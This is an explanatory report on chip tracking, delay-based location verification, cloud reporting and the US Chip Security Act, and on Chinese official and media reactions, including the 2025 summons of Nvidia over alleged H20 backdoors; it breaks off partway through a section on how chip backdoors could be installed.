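# Chinese reactions to chip tracking and compute governance as verification tools

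## What are chip tracking, cloud reporting and compute verification?

Chip tracking, cloud reporting and compute verification are ways of overseeing artificial intelligence through the machines that run it. Developers train advanced AI models on specialised processors, and "compute" means those processors and the processing power they supply. Chip tracking establishes roughly where a processor is. Cloud reporting requires companies that rent out processors to tell a government who their foreign customers are and when one of them trains a large model. Compute verification means inspecting or measuring the compute of parties to an AI agreement to check that they are keeping it. All three belong to compute governance, which means steering AI development by overseeing or allocating processing power (the Chinese term, *suanli zhili*, often has a wider meaning). The United States is moving to adopt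 some of these tools to keep its best chips out of China, and Chinese officials, scholars and media have mostly encountered them in that context.

### Why check chips?

A regulator who wants to know who is building powerful AI has few things to inspect. Unlike chips, training data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and sent across borders unseen. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this case for focusing on hardware in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They also point to scale, since frontier developers typically train a model on more than 100,000 H100s, a data-centre chip designed by the American company Nvidia. The supply chain for such chips depends on very few firms. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC of Taiwan dominates fabrication, and ASML of the Netherlands supplies essential machinery. High-end AI chips made up fewer than three in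 every million chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all of the chip industry unaffected.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual summary of these advantages: compute is detectable, quantifiable and excludable. Excludability, which means that one party can keep another from having the chips at all, matters most for China because it makes chips easier to withhold as well as to oversee. Ansari adds that the advantage is temporary because it depends on concentrated manufacturing, which may not last much longer than the research needed to build the more ambitious checks.

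The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. The rules govern sales but do not establish where a chip ends up (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). In the smuggling cases that *5G CATS* reviews, investigators reconstructed the chips' routes from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Congress is now negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, and the act would require some check against diversion on exported chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Senate Banking chair supports a slate of chip measures in that bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

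### Three families of tools

Location verification checks which region a chip is in. It shows that a particular chip is switched on and within some hundreds of kilometres of a given point. It does not reveal the exact address or expose the data on the chip, according to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. There is less agreement on who should run the check. The candidates, all accountable to the US government, are the chip's designer, the agency that enforces US export controls (the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS) and a third party certified by BIS. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends the third party, to avoid conflicts of interest.

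Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that report on how someone uses the chip, or that limit the use. Location verification is technically one of them, but others report or limit much more. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that would measure how much computation a training run used, show how many chips an operator had connected, or cap that number. They also describe offline licensing, in which a chip needs a digital licence that permits a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. This is a form of remote disablement, the power to switch off or slow a chip from afar, which critics call a kill switch. It differs from a backdoor, a hidden way to reach or control a device without its owner's consent, because an operator can know that a licence requirement exists.

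Many of these designs rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity. Nvidia already offers a commercial version in its Fleet Intelligence service. A program on the customer's server collects measurements from each chip, signed using the chip's own certificates, which trace back to Nvidia. The program sends the measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail that the customer sees on a dashboard. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that customers install it by choice, that it can read but not change a chip's settings, and that Nvidia's chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

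Cloud reporting rules require companies that rent out chips to give the government some of what they know about their customers. For billing, these companies already record which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and how the machines connect. Ansari rates this as the most readily available form of monitoring. Software can also estimate the kind of work from patterns of power and network use. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has tested them systematically against customers who disguise their work. The American version of these rules was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set out identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reporting on very large computing clusters. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Under such rules, an official would see names, addresses and the size of a training run,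 but not the customer's code. The rules don't cover companies that own the chips they use, and a customer who splits a job among several providers may stay below every reporting threshold.

### How a delay check works

The leading technique for locating a chip relies on signal delay and the speed of light. Satellite positioning would be far more precise, to within a few metres, but its signals don't penetrate data centres well and an attacker can fake them with equipment costing about $200. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives both figures and did much to popularise the delay method.

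1. The verifier sets up a server, known as a landmark, at a known place. Each chip holds a secret key, and the verifier has the means to recognise signatures made with that key.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
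4. The landmark checks the signature, stops the clock and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

If a signal's round trip to the chip takes time *t*, and *v* is the fastest speed at which a signal can travel, the chip is at most *v* × *t* / 2 away. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond.

Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a request. The signal could travel at most 900 km each way in that time, so the chip is within 900 km of the landmark. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away. A reply from there would take more than 13 milliseconds, even if the signal travelled in a straight line through a vacuum and the chip computed its signature instantly. The chip might be in Singapore, in Kuala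 Lumpur or on Sumatra, and the check cannot distinguish between them. Any delay in the network or the chip accounts for some of the 6 milliseconds, so the true distance is almost certainly well below 900 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) draws the same bound as a disk around the server and notes that ordinary network delays make the disk larger than necessary. With several landmarks, the verifier can look for the area where the disks overlap.

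A fast reply therefore narrows down a chip's location much more than a slow one does. IAPS illustrates this with real network timings to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way. At 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in optical fibre, that puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark, and IAPS concludes that it is not plausibly in China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km, an area that covers much of China and all of Japan. The chip could therefore be inside or outside China, and an inspector would have to follow up.

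The choice of speed matters a good deal. At 300 km per millisecond, the circle for the chip that really is in Tokyo is about 1,400 km, which is wide enough to reach Shanghai, so the check can no longer rule out Shanghai. IAPS expects this problem to be common with the stricter figure, perhaps in more than half of cases. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. In the report's data, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. The practical remedy is to put landmarks close to the data centres where the chips are supposed to be.

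None of this is very expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already run a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own.

### What the check leaves open

Avellar and Grunewald concede that the method would miss chips diverted in transit, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse has no network connection. A smuggler can also keep a working chip off the internet, or delete the reporting software if it runs on the smuggler's own server. A missing response is informative only if someone keeps a register of which chips exist and where each belongs, and even then it only gives investigators a lead. CSET values the method mainly as a way to generate leads and burden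 smugglers, and thinks the debate has neglected its shortcomings.

A more forceful response to a chip that stops responding is to shut it down. In the design of Rajaraman and colleagues, each successful check allows the chip to keep computing for a short time. If a check fails, or if challenges stop arriving because someone has cut the radio link, the chip halts when that time runs out and stays halted until it passes a check. The timing has been tested only in simulation, and the design needs a 5G radio inside the chip package. Still, it shows how a few additions can turn a tracking tool into a way to disable chips remotely. Transformer rightly notes that neither delay checks nor the Chip Security Act requires an off switch, but a foreign buyer may reasonably ask whether that will change.

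Signing keys are another weak point. If an owner extracts the secret key from a chip and loads it onto a second device, that device can answer every challenge from Singapore while the real chip is used elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and specialised laboratory tools might be able to extract keys from current chips. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, their method matched 98.8% of single readings to the right chip, and all of them when it took the better of two readings. The result is promising, but the sample is very small. Each reading also took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of one millisecond in that time adds 150 km of uncertainty to the distance estimate, so it is not yet clear how well fingerprinting will work with timing-based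 location checks.

Some schemes shrink the circle by assuming ordinary internet delays. A private fibre line avoids those delays, which makes a chip look nearer than it is. A verifier who sticks to the 300 km limit can't be fooled this way, but will clear fewer honest owners.

A timed reply doesn't show what a chip is doing or who is using it. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet to train a model. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify, each with its own methods. Cloud reporting and the more intrusive hardware mechanisms would supply the information about users and purposes that location checks miss.

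### One tool, two uses

Everything described so far is unilateral enforcement, in which one state writes a rule about its own exports and checks whether people abroad obey it. The same technique may also be used for mutual verification, in which two or more states accept the same limit and each checks that the others comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists timing chips' replies among its methods for checking compliance with a treaty, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test tools that a later agreement on AI could adopt.

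Using the technique to verify an agreement to limit large training runs would require very different arrangements, though. To enforce its sales rules, Washington needs to know only that a chip is outside China, which it can establish from landmark servers in Osaka or Singapore without Beijing's help. Under an agreement, each side would need to know where the other's chips are and that the other has declared all of them. The checks would have to cover American data centres as well as Chinese ones, and Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Precise readings inside China would require landmarks there, and IAPS worries that Chinese agents could tamper with them. A Chinese inspector would have the same worry about a server in Virginia. Beijing could also hardly rely on signatures that trace back to a company under American jurisdiction.

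The consequences of a failed check also differ. In export enforcement, a failed check would likely lead to an investigation, a prosecution or the loss of future supply, and the state that wrote the rule decides which. In a bargain between governments, both sides would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation and what follows from it. Verification also faces a stronger opponent in that setting, since a smuggler usually wants to avoid discovery and a government may not care. IAPS places treaty verification among the cases that need the strongest security. Some designs are intended for this use from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, describes a chip that could prove it is in a permitted area without disclosing where it is.

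From Beijing's point of view, only the first use exists so far. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These reactions are consistent with Beijing regarding chip checks as technology denial, meaning an attempt to hold back a rival's development by keeping a technology from it. They are also consistent with Beijing objecting to American control of the checks, in which case it might accept them under an agreement that bound both sides. The two readings lead to very different expectations about whether China would ever agree to verify limits on AI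 through compute.

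## How closely are these tools tied to US export controls?

A Chinese official who calls chip tracking an instrument of technology denial is describing a purpose that the White House has stated openly. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked the government to explore location verification for advanced chips "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern", as quoted by Transformer. The plan also says that denying adversaries such chips keeps them from developing "novel military capabilities", according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of an American AI safety nonprofit.

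### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the plan appeared. A matching House bill came from members of both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In support of the bill, Cotton argues that "keeping advanced AI chips out of the hands of the Chinese Communists" is a matter of national security rather than business.

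The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, and Rehman quotes its main clauses. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". The duty would apply only as far as practicable and would cover only techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect.

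Commerce could carry out the best-known chip-tracking bill without any electronic tracking, because the mechanism the bill requires need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any one of delay checks, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would let an owner move illicit chips out before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for that reason.

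The committee's text is also slower than the original:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
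| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce judges them appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within two years of the assessment |

On this timetable, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but offers no direct evidence.

Whether the Act could lead to a kill switch matters more to a foreign buyer than any of these dates. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to critics, says the Act forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (tying a chip's operation to a permitted area). Commerce could not cite the Act as requiring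 a kill switch, but the clause as quoted would not stop Nvidia from building one or Congress from requiring one later.

In November 2026 Foster, one of the original backers of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review of plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Advanced chips would need an operating licence, verified before a chip could connect, so a chip without one would in effect be unusable. The idea is separate from the Act, and nobody has yet introduced it as a bill. But Foster sees location checks as a first step towards control over whether a chip runs at all, so foreign suspicion on this point has some basis.

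### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed the Act. Its sponsors are relying on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of that bill by mid-October 2026. House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach three chip measures, the same ones Beijing protested against in July. The last lawmaker whose consent they needed, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the final text could be released within days. Until then, the March wording is only a guide to what may become law.

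Tracking's only function in the package is to make the export restrictions in the other two measures harder to evade. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Those chips are one generation ahead of the H200s, which Washington still licenses case by case. The act also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give American partners 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, described the package as a ban on sending China chips, a ban on sending it chipmaking equipment, and a rule that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

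### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

Supporters of the Act justify it by the scale of evasion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the same number as its median estimate in 2025, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and with a range that wide, the median is little more than an informed guess.

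A Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China within three months of 2025 after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. A full year at that rate would come to about $4 billion, somewhat below the estimate for 2024 but of the same order of magnitude. The two figures cover different years, so neither confirms the other. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

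The existence of chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China, though he said Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His admission does not narrow the estimates of smuggling, but it removes the simplest argument against tracking, that there was no smuggling to find.

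The Fund uses these figures in an argument about relative power. It says the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%, and that China depends on the West for more than 90% of its AI compute. It argues that smuggled chips erode a lead America should keep for military and economic reasons. The Fund was founded out of concern about AI risk, yet it makes its case to Congress in these terms. A Chinese reader who knew the safety movement only through this campaign would have little reason to think it wanted compute checks for any other purpose.

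### The dispute over feasibility

The American chip industry opposed the Act for reasons that partly overlap with Beijing's. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the lobby group TechNet and other trade bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and standards first, and warned that the rules might cost too much and still fail. Trade associations have also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped" (not connected to outside networks) and so could never respond to a ping. The option of on-site audits deals with that objection. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association still described the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

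Nvidia, a member of the association, focused on trust. It wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The Act does not require either feature, so the objection makes more sense as a commercial position. Customers abroad may not distinguish between a chip that reports its region and one that Washington can switch off, and Nvidia loses sales if they buy elsewhere.

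Foster's account suggests that Nvidia's engineers never shared the association's doubts. In the November interview, Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in the answer. Nvidia never put the remark in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But the claim fits with a statement by Nvidia, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

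Nvidia's own actions have since made the argument outdated. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's appearance in the Senate, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. Neoclouds are companies whose business is renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. BIS uses its records in audits, and Bloomberg's reporters called the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter rules, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

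Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators who refuse. It also cites a report that the signed attestation behind the tool works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If so, the tool would not cover the older H100s that traders have sold openly in Shenzhen. The tool works for cooperative customers, but that is little evidence of how well it would work against a smuggler who controls the machine. The industry can still object on grounds of cost and security, but calling a basic location check infeasible now seems hard to justify.

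The episode also sets a precedent that makes assurances about a tool's current purpose less reliable for buyers outside America. Less than a year after launching the software as a voluntary tool, Nvidia was requiring it for a whole class of foreign customers, with the results available to American auditors. It did this under political pressure, before Congress had passed any legislation.

### Easier exports, but not to China

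Some American proposals would use hardware checks to loosen export controls. If BIS can't tell where chips go after a sale, it must either restrict exports to every country that smugglers might use or accept that many chips will be smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund contends that location checks would let American companies sell more to trusted partners without indirectly supplying China.

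The most detailed version is Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written for a policy handbook when US rules still sorted countries into three tiers. An exception in those rules let a company in a middle-tier country receive up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence, and set no cap for the country as a whole. Smugglers could collect multiple allowances by setting up shell companies, which cost a few thousand dollars each. Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 chips for buyers in less trusted destinations, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Thailand, and keeping the higher limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

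A chip would need at least one of two features to earn the certificate. One would let the exporter and BIS check regularly, for example by ping times, that the chip had not moved to a forbidden destination. The other would make the chip much less useful for training large models, for instance by withdrawing an operating licence and slowing the links between chips. Either feature would have to resist tampering. The allowance for ordinary chips would fall at once and nobody's allowance would rise, so the scheme as drafted would tighten restrictions overall, though Burga notes that other versions could reduce them. The scheme also depends on a framework that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

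Burga rules out exporting the certified chips to China or Russia because a determined state might defeat any safeguard, so China gets nothing from the bargain. The security concern is reasonable, but it means that the reward for accepting verification goes to countries such as Malaysia or Poland, while for China the same mechanism only closes a supply route. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification "only makes sense as a policy lever" while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips.

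### Which purpose came first?

Winter-Levy's remark holds for location checks as American policy, but not for the wider idea of governing AI through hardware. In 2023, two years before Cotton's bill, Yonadav Shavit's paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* described how chips could keep records that let an inspector check compliance with rules on large training runs. Shavit wrote that a government could use the method to enforce its own rules at home, and that countries could use it to verify each other's compliance with a future agreement. Washington had already been restricting chip sales to China for some months, but the paper was not written to enforce those controls.

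Location verification has a different history. Its first official use was in export enforcement, four months before the Chip Security Act took up the same purpose. A 2024 IAPS report includes treaties among the possible uses, but its worked examples are about checking whether a chip is in China. In January 2025 BIS offered foreign data-centre operators a special authorisation if they could show their chips had stayed in the approved country, and it named delay-based checks as one way to do so. Burga cites this authorisation as the clearest precedent for conditional controls.

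Work on verifying international agreements continued alongside work on export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the designs for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees appeared in 2025, the year of Cotton's bill. The same people often work on export controls and agreements. Grunewald, who explains smuggling routes to journalists, also wrote with Avellar in favour of using export controls as a trial run for treaty tools. Beijing could take this overlap to mean that the interest in mutual verification is sincere, or that talk of treaties makes denying chips to China more respectable. The publication record is consistent with either reading.

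The March version of the Act puts duties on exported chips but none on chips in American data centres. It gives other governments no role in the checks and does not limit what the United States may build. Its closest provision to mutual verification allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman, a supporter of the bill, would make that record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later, but this is not one of the bill's stated aims. The Chinese reading is accurate for the Act and largely accurate for location verification as Washington has used it. It is wrong when applied to all compute verification, because researchers designed some of it from the start for limits that would bind both sides.

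The March wording covers chips exported to any foreign country, and Washington still permits some sales of H200s to Chinese companies. Chips that Chinese companies buy legally would therefore apparently need a security mechanism too. The Commerce Department would have to choose among an audit inside a Chinese data centre, a certificate from an American company, and a signed reply from the chip itself.

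## Why did Beijing summon Nvidia over the H20 chip?

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market. The CAC cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips and American experts who thought the technology was ready. It did not announce that anyone had found a backdoor. The best-known Chinese complaint about chip tracking was therefore a response to a proposal, made before any tracking rule existed. Over the following weeks, Chinese specialists showed how someone could hide a backdoor in a chip like the H20 and that a buyer would have trouble ruling it out, but none produced evidence that the H20 contained one.

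### The warning and the summons

The Trump administration had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, about two weeks before the summons, Didi Tang of the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Asia Times cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had just ordered another 300,000 of the chips from its manufacturer.

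On 21 July, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors that their makers had planted during design or production. Chinascope's *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'* (2025) summarises the post. According to the ministry, a maker could then send a signal to turn on a camera or collect data. Attackers could also misuse remote maintenance functions or add a backdoor through an update. The ministry advised organisations that handle secrets to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

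The ministry publishes such warnings regularly, so the post is weak evidence of a plan against Nvidia. *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* (Purbrick, 2025) describes an ongoing online campaign that teaches citizens to be suspicious of foreigners, and traces it to the ministry's decision in 2023 to raise its public profile. The post did put chip backdoors in the news the same week the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location verification.

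The CAC was much more specific about its reasons. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it first claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It then said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in advanced chips sold abroad, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. The state news agency Xinhua worded the first claim more cautiously in English, writing that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks, as carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The CAC did not provide test results, identify an affected version of the chip's software or explain how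 an attacker would get in.

It did not name the American experts either. The closest match is Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), an interview-based report from that May. Bill Foster, a House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent specialists agreed. But Reuters described stopping an unlicensed chip from starting up as more complex, and Foster was only beginning to ask chipmakers how they would do it. If this was the CAC's source, the CAC was right about tracking but overstated the readiness of remote shutdown. The statement also did not clearly distinguish between a technology being mature and its running in a particular chip.

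People close to the CAC told George Chen, who writes for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, that the regulator was concerned about future risks (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). They said the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely, and the CAC wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chipmakers. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the statement better than the discovery of a backdoor would, because a regulator that had found one would have had little need to quote American politicians.

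### Nvidia's denial and the media campaign

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a remote way to access or control them. Nvidia thus directly denied the charge about shutdown but was less clear about tracking, since a chip can reveal its region without giving anyone remote access or control.

The next day, news outlets around the world reported that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. The quotation came from a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", which the paper published on a social media account, as InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* correctly noted. The commentary never appeared in the printed newspaper. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, traced it to Meng Fanzhe, a young commentary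 editor who signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Meng did not use the byline that the paper reserves for commentaries expressing the leadership's agreed view. Bandurski reads the post as an officially tolerated attack, written to spread online. It is good evidence that the authorities wanted Nvidia under pressure, but it does little to show that the leadership had settled on a demand for proof.

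Other experts in state media still treated the backdoors as hypothetical. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told China Daily that Nvidia would be digging its own grave if its chips really had them. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, thought tracking functions were technically viable but expected them to severely damage Nvidia's business. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reproduces both remarks. Xiang's point also supports Nvidia, because the risk of such damage gives the company a strong reason not to install tracking functions secretly.

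Chinese commentary grew harsher during August. On August 8, MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) reported that specialists writing in a state-affiliated outlet wanted stronger reviews of imported chips and their firmware. The longest attack, Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), appeared two days later. It also called the H20 outdated and inefficient, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A Xinhua commentary, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, then accused some US lawmakers of pushing for "hardware kill switches" through bills such as the Chip Security Act.

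By 22 August, the charge against Nvidia was no longer conditional, although there was no new finding about the H20. In a CCTV report that the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 (ET Net) relayed, the security specialist Yan Huaizhi compared American chip backdoors to an electronic key that a seller hides in a smart lock, and called them "technological hegemony". The incidents in the report were a cyberattack on a Chinese energy technology company and a tampered component in a Chinese brand of television, neither of which involved an AI chip.

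### What a summons means in Chinese law

The Chinese term for the CAC's action is *yuetan*, translated as a summons, an interview or a talk. Officials call in the person responsible for a company, raise a problem and expect the company to correct it. In competition cases, such interviews fall between guidance and investigation, according to a ProMarket article. They have no direct legal effect, but tougher enforcement often follows.

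The CAC cited three laws. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant clauses, which let an authority that finds significant risks summon companies that operate networks or process data or personal information. A chipmaker does not obviously fit any of these groups, though the Cybersecurity Law separately requires suppliers to fix security defects in their products and tell users about them. The fine for refusing is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000). Nvidia's revenue from China in its previous financial year was $17 billion.

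A formal cybersecurity review is a much greater threat:

| | Summons | Cybersecurity review |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ground | An authority finds a significant risk | A product may affect national security |
| Who can start it | The regulator in charge | An infrastructure operator by filing, or the government itself with approval from a central Party commission |
| Immediate duty | Explain the risk and correct it | Cooperate with an examination that involves 13 government departments |
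| Result for a chip supplier | No penalty from the summons itself | Possible loss of all sales to critical infrastructure operators |
| Example | Nvidia, July 2025 | Micron, March to May 2023 |

The CAC opened such a review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, on 31 March 2023 with a notice a few lines long, which Stanford University's DigiChina (2023) translated in full. WilmerHale's client alert *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023) describes it as probably the first review that the CAC had begun on its own initiative against a foreign company under these rules. Seven weeks later the CAC announced that Micron had failed, and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying its products. The CAC did not name the risks or the products, as South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* pointed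 out. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

The Micron case matters for Nvidia because a supplier can fail such a review without having any backdoor. According to WilmerHale, the factors reviewers consider include illegal control of infrastructure, theft of data, and the risk that political, diplomatic or trade events will interrupt supply. US export controls raise that last risk for every American chipmaker. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, attributed the choice of Micron at the time to the shocks that changing US export rules had caused in chip supply. Beijing could therefore have excluded the H20 on grounds that Washington would find hard to dispute, having itself banned the chip for three months in 2025.

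The CAC chose to raise the issue of backdoors in a summons, and officials did not use the words "cybersecurity review". Geopolitechs thought a review would become more likely if Washington kept promoting location checks and Nvidia failed to persuade the regulator. Chen noted that a summons can end without further action, as Walmart's had that March, and expected H20 sales to stay strong. Officials soon undercut that forecast by advising firms against buying the chip, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported.

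### Could someone hide a backdoor in an H20?

The technical case rests largely on Yuyuan Tantian's article and *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Watch out! There are many ways to install chip backdoors"), a report by Ma and Wu (2025) in the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. Both draw on Qi'anxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, which described two ways to disable a chip.

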